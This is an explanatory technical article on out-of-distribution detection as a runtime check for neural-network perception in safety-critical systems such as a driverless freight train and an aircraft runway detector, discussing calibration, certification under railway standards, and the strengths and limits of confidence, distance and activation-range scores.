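# Out-of-distribution detection as a certified runtime check on neural networks in safety-critical systems

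## Neural network predictions, runtime checks and the meaning of "certified"

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning system is running, inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced its training data. Inputs that do come from that distribution are called in-distribution. A neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to example data, returns an output for any input in the right format, even if it is very unlike those examples. In driving, surgery or train control, a wrong output can kill. Engineers have therefore proposed adding a second component that decides, for each input, whether the rest of the system may use the network's prediction. This component is a runtime check, also called a runtime monitor or safety monitor. Whether a safety authority should give such a check any credit is an open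 question.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) studies a freight train that runs at up to 120 km/h on ordinary European lines with nobody on board. Driverless metros have existed for decades, but their designers can neglect unexpected obstacles because the tracks are secured and the platforms have doors. Designers of a train for open lines have to account for such obstacles. The paper proposes several redundant detection channels, but one forward-facing camera and one network are enough to show the problem. For each image, the network outputs "obstacle" or "no obstacle", and the dangerous failure is "no obstacle" when something is on the track.

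### From an image to a probability

The camera delivers an image as a grid of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function, until two numbers remain, one per class. These are the logits, and they can take any value. A last step, the softmax function, turns them into figures between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

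$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. If the logit for "no obstacle" is 4 and the logit for "obstacle" is 1, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so a gap of 3 always gives the class with the larger logit a probability of 0.95, and a gap of 7 gives it 0.999.

Developers train the network by running labelled images through it and adjusting the weights step by step to reduce a loss. This is usually the cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, a probability of 0.99 gives about 0.01, and the loss reaches zero only at a probability of 1. So even when the network classifies every training image correctly, training can still lower the loss by widening the gaps between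 the logits. This pushes probabilities towards 1 on the training images, but training does not constrain the output on other kinds of images.

A network's softmax output has the mathematical form of a probability distribution, but it need not match the true class probabilities, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, and it is often overconfident. An output of 0.95 for a clear track may therefore mean a less than 95% chance that the track is clear. In a calibrated network, about 95 in 100 predictions with probability 0.95 are right, which developers can test on labelled data. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applies such a test to a network that separates vehicles from animals, using 10,000 standard test images, and reports badly calibrated raw scores. Developers can often correct poor calibration after training. According to *Temperature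 Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Guo and colleagues established that modern deep networks are much more overconfident than earlier ones, and proposed dividing all logits by one fitted constant. Later work found better calibration in vision transformers, a newer type of network, at least on in-distribution data.

A calibrated network on the train is still wrong five times in a hundred at a confidence of 0.95, and nobody can tell from that number which five. Calibration is also an average over the data used to measure it, and may not hold on other data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves an extreme case of this for a very common family of networks. These networks divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions and compute a linear function, plus a constant, in each. When almost any input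 is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually stays within one region, where the gap between the logits grows linearly with the factor, so the top probability approaches 1. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to camera images, but experiments with images point the same way. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a network trained on handwritten digits has very low uncertainty on some pictures of clothing and high uncertainty on some genuine digits.

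The train's network also cannot output "neither" or "unknown" for, say, a sheet of plastic blown across the rails, because its two probabilities must add up to 1.

### The check as a loop

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a runtime monitor as a component that identifies and rejects unsafe data during operation. On the train, this check runs on every image. The network computes its prediction, and the check computes a score, a single number that is higher the less familiar or less certain the case. The check then compares the score with a threshold that the developers fixed beforehand. If the score does not exceed the threshold, the check accepts the prediction and the train's controller acts on it. If the score exceeds it, the check rejects the prediction and the system uses its fallback, in which the train brakes or a remote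 operator takes over.

The simplest score is one minus the highest softmax probability. For the image above that is 0.05, so the check accepts the prediction at a threshold of 0.1 and rejects it at 0.02. Other scores measure how far the image lies from the training data.

The fallback deserves as much design effort as the out-of-distribution score. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that recovery should not depend on getting a better prediction when the input comes from a category the network does not know. A train that slows down and takes more pictures may get past a moment of glare, but more pictures will not help if they show a kind of object that the network cannot represent. Railways have an advantage over aviation here because a stationary train is usually in a safe state, while an aircraft on its landing approach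 has no equivalent.

Engineers have long built safety monitors from plain rules. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that compares its braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest object. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for raw pixels, so the check uses a statistical score instead. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, add that rules about values inside the network are just as opaque, which is why developers turned to monitors that learn statistical patterns from data. These monitors therefore depend on data, as the networks they check do.

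### Four outcomes, counted in two ways

As an invented example of what can be counted, suppose the developers run the check on 10,000 labelled images, of which 9,900 are in-distribution and 100 are OOD.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution input | 9,801 | 99 (false alarms) |
| OOD input | 20 (missed detections) | 80 |

A false alarm is the rejection of an in-distribution input, and a missed detection is the acceptance of an OOD input. The other two cells hold the cases in which the check sorted the images as intended. Nothing in this table depends on whether the network's predictions were correct. For that the developers have to sort the same 10,000 images again:

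| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right prediction | 9,791 | 120 |
| Wrong prediction | 30 | 59 |

Suppose that 25 of the 30 accepted wrong predictions concern in-distribution images and five concern OOD images. Then 15 of the 20 OOD images that the check missed did no harm, because the network happened to classify them correctly. The first table does not count the 25 in-distribution errors as failures of the check. This is a realistic case. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) observes that even the training data often contain images that the network misclassifies, and a check that recognises only unfamiliar inputs has no basis for rejecting them. Guérin and colleagues distinguish the effects of the two kinds of mistake: rejecting valid inputs reduces the system's availability, and accepting wrong predictions reduces its safety.

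Even the second table is too coarse for the train, because it does not separate the two kinds of wrong prediction. Reporting an obstacle on a clear track delays the train, whereas missing a real obstacle may kill someone. Gleirscher and colleagues count only the missed obstacle as the hazard. They call it a false negative, but Guérin and colleagues use that term for a wrong prediction that the monitor accepts. A train collides only when the network misses an obstacle and the check accepts the result.

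Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake against the other. A threshold low enough to reject everything lets no error through, but it also keeps the train from running. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) aims to raise safety without lowering availability by having the monitor step in only when necessary. In practice, nearly any check reduces availability somewhat, and the debate is over how much reduction is acceptable.

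### Two senses of "certified"

Researchers in machine learning and control theory often use "certified" for a mathematical guarantee that a quantity stays within a stated bound if certain assumptions hold. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) gives such a guarantee for a runtime monitor. A barrier certificate is a function of a system's state that proves the system stays in a safe region, provided the function meets certain conditions as the system moves. During operation, the monitor collects evidence that one of these conditions fails, and it raises an alarm when the evidence crosses a boundary. If the condition holds, the probability of an alarm within one episode of operation is at most α, a level the designers choose, no matter when the episode stops. This guarantee limits false alarms but does not by itself limit how often the monitor misses a real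 violation.

In the railway industry, certification means that an authority permits a product to operate because it has met conditions set in advance. The main document behind that decision is the safety case, which Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments. Someone must approve it before deployment, and the operator must maintain it for as long as the system runs. *EN 50129:2018* (2018), from the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC, makes a safety case a condition for accepting electronic signalling systems, and CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) keeps this condition. A European regulation also allows a simplified approach for computer vision whose functions and interfaces are "similar" to those of the human driver it replaces,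 as Tagiew and Balaji (2025) explain in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*. However, there are few published measurements of how well human drivers detect obstacles.

Both senses of "certified" apply when a developer offers a theorem as evidence in a safety case. Even if the proof is correct, the authority must still check whether the theorem's assumptions hold on the actual line, including in fog and at dusk, and whether the quantity it bounds is the one that matters for collisions.

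### Integrity levels and learned behaviour

Railway engineers define "safe enough" partly in numbers. For each hazard, a condition that could lead to an accident, they derive a tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest accepted frequency of the dangerous failure, usually per hour. Gleirscher and colleagues use 10⁻⁷ per hour for missed obstacles on freight trains. The THR determines the safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4 (strictest), of the function that guards against the hazard. The SIL sets both how rare dangerous failures must be and how strictly the developers must work, because failures can be random or systematic. Hardware breaks at random, at rates engineers can estimate, while design faults are systematic and produce the same failure whenever the same conditions return. A misclassification by a fixed network is systematic, since the network will normally give the same wrong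 answer to an identical image, and it looks random only because nobody knows which images the network will encounter on the line.

Conventional software assurance limits design faults by tracing each system requirement down to software requirements, then an architecture, then components, and verifying every step. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the European standard for railway software, explains why this fails for machine learning. The requirement "detect obstacles" cannot be broken down into parts of the network, and no identifiable group of weights handles fallen trees. The training data probably represent only some of the situations that can occur. Testers cannot establish how much of the behaviour their tests have covered, and they cannot make up for this by analysing the program text, because the learned structure cannot be analysed that way. The standard therefore marks machine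 learning "not recommended" for SIL 1 to 4, which means a developer who uses it anyway must document the reasons. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) finds no standardised certification pathway for deep learning in this field.

The runtime check appeals to engineers because it is meant to catch inputs that the training data does not cover. Part of it is also easy to assure, since comparing a score with a threshold takes only a few lines of code, which conventional methods can verify. But the score usually comes from the network's outputs or internal values. Correct code does not guarantee that the score will be high on the images where the network errs, and only data can show whether it is.

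A certifier would therefore first ask how often the check stops the train unnecessarily, per hour or per journey, because a train that keeps braking on clear track blocks the line and tempts its operator to raise the threshold. The certifier would then ask how often the check passes a dangerous error, a false "no obstacle" result that the controller acts on, and what evidence the developers have for both rates. The developers can estimate the first rate by recording ordinary journeys and counting the unnecessary stops. For the second, they need images on which the network misses an obstacle and the check accepts the result, and such images are rare and hard to collect in advance.

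## What "out of distribution" means and how it differs from "wrong"

Researchers define "out of distribution" differently, so the meaning of a developer's claim that a check catches 99% of out-of-distribution images depends on the definition used. The term can refer to images outside the conditions that the designers wrote down, outside the distribution that produced the training data, or outside the set that the network classifies correctly. A certifier cares most about wrong predictions, but much of the research tests whether checks detect images from outside the training distribution.

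### Three boundaries

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written description of the conditions under which a system is meant to work. Dario and colleagues define the ODD for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing by four conditions: the runway has the usual markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, the runway is fully visible, and it is clear daylight without fog or rain. The cone is defined by ranges, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the track and at most 10 degrees of roll to either side. An ordinary program can check most of this against the aircraft's position and attitude, without analysing the image.

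Developers don't have the full training distribution, only a sample from it, their training images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detection. Roughly, a second distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has almost none. For example, photographs of cars are OOD for a classifier of animals. The definition applies to whole collections of images, and single images are harder to classify as OOD or in-distribution. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding that new test images almost never lie between the training images in the mathematical sense, because images have so many dimensions. Strictly, then, only the training images are certain to be in-distribution. In practice, researchers count the test images that come with a training set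 as in-distribution and take their OOD images from elsewhere.

The model scope is the set of inputs on which the network is right. Guérin and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer. An input outside this set is out of model scope. The scope belongs to one particular network, and retraining changes it. Nobody can list its members, since that would require the true answer for every possible image, but on labelled data developers only have to run the network and compare.

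The training data and the operational design domain (ODD) overlap only partly. When Dario and colleagues compared a public training set of landing images with their approach cone, only 7,868 of the 12,212 images were inside it, so more than a third came from conditions in which the system was not meant to operate. An ODD also usually contains situations that the training data do not cover. Hodge and colleagues distinguish such gaps in the data from gaps in the model, where the data were there but training failed to produce the right behaviour. Collecting more images may close a gap in the data, but a gap in the model calls for different training.

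### New appearances and new objects

In covariate shift, the same kinds of object look different, as when a network trained on daytime images runs at night, while in semantic shift, new kinds of object appear. With $x$ for the input and $y$ for its label, Hodge and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in $p(x)$, the frequency of different inputs, while $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label for a given input, stays the same. The causes they list for it include a blurred camera, more fog than the designers expected, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain. They also count a change in the meaning of a label as semantic shift. If a railway decided that thin branches no longer counted as obstacles, the images would stay the same but some of the correct labels would change.

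Researchers broadly agree that a check should reject an object for which the network has no class, but they disagree about covariate shift. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) reports that most work on OOD detection leaves it out, while some researchers want the check to accept all images affected by it and others want it to reject them all. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because "dog" is a known class and the network should still recognise it. Yet their formal definition, taken literally, would make a collection of heavily blurred dog images OOD for a network trained only on sharp ones. Dario and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, treat covariate shift as a threat that an OOD check should catch.

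The disagreement affects how developers build the network. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that developers design networks to give the same answer when only the appearance changes, so the output is a poor signal of such a change. They also tested a training method that makes a network uncertain on a set of unfamiliar images. The method detected new classes better on most of their benchmarks, but it cut accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance by more than 10%. A developer of the train's network would have to decide whether the network should keep working at dusk or report dusk images as out of distribution.

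### Five hard cases

| Input | Outside the ODD? | Outside the training distribution? | Outside the model scope? | Should the check reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway with an eagle in one corner | No | Strictly, yes | Probably not | No |
| Chinese traffic sign, car built for Europe | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Rare European sign, same car | No | Disputed | Often | Yes, if the network misreads it |
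| Fog during landing | Yes | Yes, if trained on clear weather | For some images | Yes under the ODD, otherwise disputed |
| Bicycle lying on the rails | No | Yes, if no training image shows one | Unknown | Yes, if the network reports a clear track |

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) gives the example of an image containing an eagle. No training image contains an eagle, so this image could not have come from the training distribution, yet Valentin expects the network to make a good prediction. It is extremely difficult to define, in terms of pixels, what makes such an image "close enough" to the training data.

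Both traffic signs come from Hodge and colleagues. For the Chinese sign, the car's position may show that it has left its ODD, so no image score is needed. The rare sign is harder to classify. Hodge and colleagues count it as OOD relative to the model, because a few training images may not be enough to learn it. But Li and colleagues distinguish OOD inputs from outliers, which can come from a sparse part of the training distribution. Under the strict definition the sign is in-distribution, so rejecting it counts as a false alarm even if the network has misread it and the rejection prevents an accident.

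Fog is outside the landing system's ODD, so nobody has argued that the system is safe in fog, and an authority would want foggy images rejected even when the network is right. A railway could hardly stop its freight trains every foggy morning, so it would more likely include fog in the ODD and collect foggy training images. A foggy image would then be inside the ODD and in-distribution.

The type of shift depends on how the developers define the classes. For a network that distinguishes cars, people and trees, a bicycle is a semantic shift, and every available answer is wrong. The train's network has only two classes, and a bicycle counts as an obstacle, so a correct answer exists and the check matters only if the network reports a clear track.

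### The argument for rejecting unfamiliar inputs, and the objection

The usual argument for OOD checks assumes that networks do well on data like their training data and badly on other data. If both assumptions hold, rejecting unfamiliar inputs removes the errors and keeps the good predictions. There is evidence for both. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38% as the brightness increased.

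The same figures also show that the argument's two premises are true only as tendencies, while its conclusion needs them to hold almost without exception. At the first step, the images are arguably unfamiliar, so a perfect OOD check would reject them all, even though the network still classifies four out of five correctly. The same check would accept all the original images, including the 6% that the network gets wrong.

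To measure the effect, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD check, using their knowledge of which source each test image came from. They paired each of three in-distribution image sets with nine OOD sets, covering new classes, changed appearance and adversarial attacks (small alterations designed to cause errors), and tested two network designs on each pair, for a total of 54 scenarios. They counted how many of the network's errors the check rejected. New classes are the most favourable case, since these networks are wrong on every image of an unknown class. Even there, the check missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios. It missed more under changed appearance and attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

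The figure for new classes probably overstates the share of errors the check would catch in operation, because it depends on how many OOD images the test contains. Suppose a network makes 500 errors on 10,000 familiar images and is wrong on all 10,000 images of new classes. A perfect OOD check then catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. If the test instead has only 100 images of new classes, which is closer to ordinary operation, the same check catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17%.

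Guérin and colleagues also compared six real checks across the 54 scenarios, and the rankings differed depending on whether they scored the checks on detecting OOD images or on catching errors. The best check on an OOD benchmark may therefore not be the one that catches the most errors.

### Replies to the objection

Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge checks by the network errors they reject. Averly and Chao likewise propose that a check should accept every input the deployed network classifies correctly and reject all others, whatever the cause of the error. In their experiments, the best detection score depended on whether the inputs were new classes, misclassified familiar images or misclassified images with a changed appearance. Plain softmax confidence often beat newer methods on both groups of misclassified images. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From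 a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) keeps the term "in-distribution" but reserves it for images similar to those training images on which the network's answer matches the human label.

This is the right measure for errors on labelled data, but achieving it is as hard as the original task. With two classes, a check that rejected exactly the wrong predictions would let the train's network detect obstacles perfectly, because the other answer would be correct after each rejection.

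One can also defend OOD checks without assuming that they predict errors. Developers can count errors only on the data they have, and the resulting error rate applies only to similar conditions. Hodge and colleagues stress that safety claims depend on the context they were made for, and that guarantees may fail outside it. On this view, the check rejects a strange image because the test results do not cover it, even though the prediction may well be right. Errors on in-distribution inputs remain, and testing has to show that their rate is acceptable. I find this the most convincing role for an OOD check in a safety case, though it means the safety case cannot claim that the check reduces those errors.

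A developer may want a check that both catches misclassified inputs and separates in-distribution from OOD inputs. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best strategy has to trade off these two goals, whereas existing OOD methods output a single uncertainty score.

Valentin instead redefines OOD by performance, with aviation in mind. The definition considers many versions of the network, trained with different random starting points, resampled data or different designs. An input is in-distribution if it has a true label, the networks' uncertainty estimates are very likely to be reliable for such inputs, and their predictions are close to each other. The eagle image would probably be in-distribution, but a picture of a cat would be OOD because it has no correct approach angle.

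While running, a system can directly test only one of these conditions, the agreement between networks. Valentin acknowledges that agreement is weak evidence, since similar models can agree far from the training data and all be wrong. He proposes combining very different network designs, but he only conjectures that they would disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Uncertainty estimates can be judged reliable only across a group of predictions. Guérin and colleagues' performance-based definition also applies to groups, since it classifies a set of images as OOD if the network's accuracy on that set falls below a chosen limit. This could reveal a decline over weeks of operation, but it can't determine whether a train should brake in response to a single image.

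*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the internal values of a network that locates runway corners, and breaks them down into 512 recurring patterns. Some patterns occur about equally often in images from two simulators and two satellite services, so they probably reflect the runway itself, while others are tied to the style of one source. The check accepts a prediction if enough of the patterns selected as useful are present. Using only 34 patterns, it separated runway images from crops with all four runway corners outside the frame with an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it ranked the two images correctly in 96% of random pairs with one image from each group. However, about a fifth of the selected patterns were tied to the style of one source. The experiment also does not show whether the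 check rejects a prediction that puts a visible runway in the wrong place. The idea is harder to apply to the train, where "no obstacle" is correct precisely when the features of an obstacle are absent.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues use a separate check for each boundary and run the three checks in series. The ODD check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach cone. The OOD check uses only the image, and they use "OOD" only for inputs that are inside the ODD but unlike the training data. The model-scope check uses the network's internal values or outputs. Under this scheme, many methods that their inventors call OOD detection, including softmax confidence, count as model-scope checks.

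After removing the training images outside the cone, they trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five other runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 further runways. They counted a detection as correct only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least 70% of the area they covered together. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or reported a false one.

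The OOD check measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges. It fits a curve to each measure over the training images and rejects an image with an extreme value on any of them, for example in the outermost 1%. The model-scope check records the values in the last layer before the output for every correct training detection, groups them, and puts a box around each group. During operation, it looks for detections whose values fall outside the boxes. It cannot catch a runway that the network misses completely, because without a detection there are no values to check, and on a railway a missed object is the dangerous case.

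Dario and colleagues report three quantities as shares of all test images: the safety gain (wrong predictions rejected), the residual hazard (wrong predictions accepted) and the availability cost (correct predictions rejected). The table's last column, the error rate among accepted predictions, can be calculated from these.

| Checks in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong among accepted |
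|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD + model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD + model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the checks roughly halve the number of errors that get through, largely by rejecting 41% of all images. Among the predictions they accept, 17.7% are still wrong, compared with 20.2% without any check. Their safety gain is 9.7%, while rejecting 41% of the images at random would have given about 8.2%. Only the model-scope check does clearly better than chance on its own. It catches 4.0%, compared with 2.1% if the same number of images were rejected at random.

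Dario and colleagues see the three checks as complementary because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. But three checks with the same separate gains that fired independently would reach about 10.2%, so the small overlap is weak evidence that each catches its own kind of error.

In a second experiment, they added brightness, fog, noise or one of two kinds of blur to the test images, at three strengths each. They could not use the ODD check here. Fog violates the written ODD, but the data set has no weather information, and adding fog to an image does not change the aircraft's recorded position. The fog results, converted here into shares of wrong and of correct predictions, show what the other two checks respond to.

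| Fog | Network wrong | OOD check rejects, of wrong / of correct predictions | Model-scope check rejects, of wrong / of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Medium | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Heavy | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |

The OOD check detects fog, but it hardly distinguishes the foggy images the network gets wrong from those it gets right. In light and medium fog, it rejects correct predictions slightly more often than wrong ones. The model-scope check rejects wrong predictions about twice as often as correct ones but still accepts most wrong predictions. Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such conditions are rare in practice, but this reasoning would not apply to a railway whose lines are often foggy.

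Neither check was reliable across all the alterations. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The OOD check rejected every image, while the model-scope check caught only about 6% of the errors. Dario and colleagues say the model-scope check did poorly because it depends on the network, whose internal values the noise also disturbs, and they recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first. But under medium "frosted" blur, the OOD check caught only about 16% of the errors. Dario and colleagues chose simple checks to illustrate their scheme, so others may do better, but they conclude that availability with the current checks is too low for safety-critical use.

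## How confidence and distance scores work and where they fail

Dario and colleagues used deliberately simple checks in the runway experiment. Much of the research on OOD detection is about finding better scores, most of which use either the network's features or its logits. The features are the list of numbers that the last layer before the output computes from an image, and the output layer combines them linearly into the logits. Confidence scores use the logits or the softmax probabilities. Distance scores usually compare the image's features with those of the training images.

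Developers can add either kind of score to a trained network without retraining it. According to *SABRE* (2026), the maximum softmax probability dates from 2017, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance from 2018, the energy score from 2020 and the nearest-neighbour distance from 2022. All are still standard points of comparison. Many papers define the scores with the opposite sign, so a high score means a familiar image.

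### Confidence scores

One minus the maximum softmax probability costs almost nothing, because the network already computes the probabilities:

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_i p_i$$

Entropy uses all the probabilities:

$$s(x) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With many classes, entropy distinguishes an image that could belong to either of two classes from one that could belong to any of fifty. With two classes, as on the train, entropy and the highest class probability always rank images in the same order, so with matching thresholds they flag the same images.

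The energy score uses the logits $z_i$ directly:

$$s(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

Unlike softmax, energy depends on the size of the logits as well as on the gaps between them. Logits of 14 and 11 give the same probabilities as logits of 4 and 1, but the energies are −14.05 and −4.05. The method relies on familiar images producing large logits. However, adding the same constant to every logit of an image leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged, so training does not directly control the level that energy measures.

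ODIN adds two steps to the softmax score. It divides the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, which makes the probabilities less extreme. It also changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability, and then runs the network again:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log \max_i p_i(x;T)\right), \qquad s(x) = 1 - \max_i p_i(\tilde{x};T)$$

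ODIN assumes that its pixel change raises the top probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Finding the direction of that change takes a backward pass, so ODIN roughly triples the computation per image. With two classes, the temperature alone does not change the ranking of images, so any benefit on the train would have to come from the pixel change.

### Distance scores

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features $h$ lie from the nearest class mean $\mu_c$, in units of the normal spread:

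$$s(x) = \min_c \,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features within the classes, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. A deviation of 2 therefore counts for less in a feature that often varies by 2 than in one that hardly varies. For a network with 2,048 features, the matrix has about four million entries. The formula treats each class as a single cloud of points and gives all the clouds the same shape. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) cites evidence that the plain version does worse on near-OOD images, which resemble the training classes. It also cites a relative version that researchers have proposed as a correction. This version subtracts the distance to one cloud fitted to all the training data. Another variant, Mahalanobis++, first scales every feature vector to the same length.

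The k-nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It is the distance from the image's features to those of the $k$-th closest training image:

$$s(x) = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

The system has to store the training features and search them for every new image. ImageNet, a standard dataset, has about 1.28 million training photographs, so storing 2,048 features for each means storing about 2.6 billion numbers, although developers can store a subset.

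Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, measure distance between softmax outputs instead. For each class, they average the probabilities over all correct training predictions to get a centroid $m_c$. The score is the distance from the new output $p$ to the centroid of the predicted class $\hat{c}$:

$$s(x) = \lVert p - m_{\hat{c}} \rVert$$

This adds little computation, since the system stores only one short list of probabilities per class. Two softmax outputs can be at most √2, about 1.41, apart. In a network for handwritten digits, the centroids were between 1.37 and 1.40 apart, so the network separated the classes almost as far as possible. One image of a 6 had probabilities of 0.495 for "6" and 0.491 for "5", and it lay about 0.70 from both centroids. The softmax probabilities already showed this ambiguity. Despite its name, the score contains no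 information about the features beyond what the softmax output retains.

### Normal ranges of neuron activations

A third group of monitors records the values that neurons normally take. The model-scope check in the runway experiment was a box monitor. Each box covers the range between the lowest and highest values that each neuron took on a group of training images. For a classifier, each class has its own boxes, and developers can enlarge them to reduce false alarms.

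A single unusual training image can greatly widen a box. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues therefore compute a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each neuron and class, and treat the interval from $\mu - k\sigma$ to $\mu + k\sigma$ as normal. With $k$ close to 2, the interval contains about 95% of the training values if they follow a bell curve. But if 100 neurons varied independently, all of them would be within their intervals for only 0.6% of familiar images, so the monitor rejects a prediction only when too many neurons are outside. On handwritten digits, it detected 73.5% of the images of withheld digits using the last of eight layers, but only 44.6% using the fifth.

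Separate intervals for each neuron don't capture how neurons vary together. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) address this in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* by grouping the training images within each class and computing intervals for each group. They set every monitor to reject 10% of correct predictions and counted how many wrong predictions it caught. Among misclassified CIFAR-10 test images, the original monitor caught 10.8%, barely more than the 10% that random rejection would have caught. The grouped version caught 21.7%, and a version with a full covariance matrix, as in the Mahalanobis distance, caught 24.2%. On German traffic signs, the original monitor caught 41.1% and the grouped version 49.9%.

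The method also works for object detectors, which find and classify several objects in an image. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (2022), Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues use one set of intervals for the whole image instead of one per class. The monitor therefore produces a score even when the detector finds nothing, which is the case that matters on the train. They tested it on a detector trained on street scenes from the Cityscapes data set, with a threshold that rejected 3 of 100 familiar images. It rejected all 100 images from KITTI, another data set recorded by a car in a German city. When they added noise that people can hardly see to the Cityscapes images, the monitor rejected only 7 of 100. They report that the detector already found far fewer objects with this noise, though it still detected large ones. With stronger noise,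 the monitor rejected at least 91 of 100 images. They do not report how well the detector did on the KITTI images, so it is hard to tell whether rejecting them makes the system safer.

### Two images on which the scores disagree

Consider an invented network with three classes (car, person and tree) and two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Its output layer computes the logits $h_1$ for car, $h_2$ for person and $-h_1-h_2$ for tree. There are four training images per class:

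| Class | Features of the training images | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Car | (3, 2), (3, −2), (5, 2), (5, −2) | (4, 0) |
| Person | (1, 2), (−1, 2), (1, 6), (−1, 6) | (0, 4) |
| Tree | (−3, −2), (−3, −6), (−5, −2), (−5, −6) | (−4, −4) |

Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated.

Image A shows a car in poor light. Its features are (2.5, 2), so its logits are 2.5, 2 and −4.5. The exponentials are 12.18, 7.39 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 19.58, gives probabilities of 0.622, 0.377 and 0.001. Image B shows an object that belongs to none of the classes but strongly activates the feature typical of cars. Its features are (10, 0), so its logits are 10, 0 and −10, and the probability of "car" is 0.99995.

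Both images are closest to the car mean in Mahalanobis distance. Image A scores (2.5 − 4)²/1 + (2 − 0)²/4 = 3.25, and image B scores (10 − 4)²/1 + 0 = 36. Every training image scores 2.

| Score | Image A | Image B | Less familiar or certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus maximum softmax | 0.38 | 0.00005 | A |
| Entropy | 0.67 | 0.0005 | A |
| Energy | −2.97 | −10.00 | A |
| ODIN with T = 10, without the pixel change | 0.59 | 0.33 | A |
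| Distance to softmax centroid | 0.42 | 0.12 | A |
| Mahalanobis distance | 3.25 | 36 | B |
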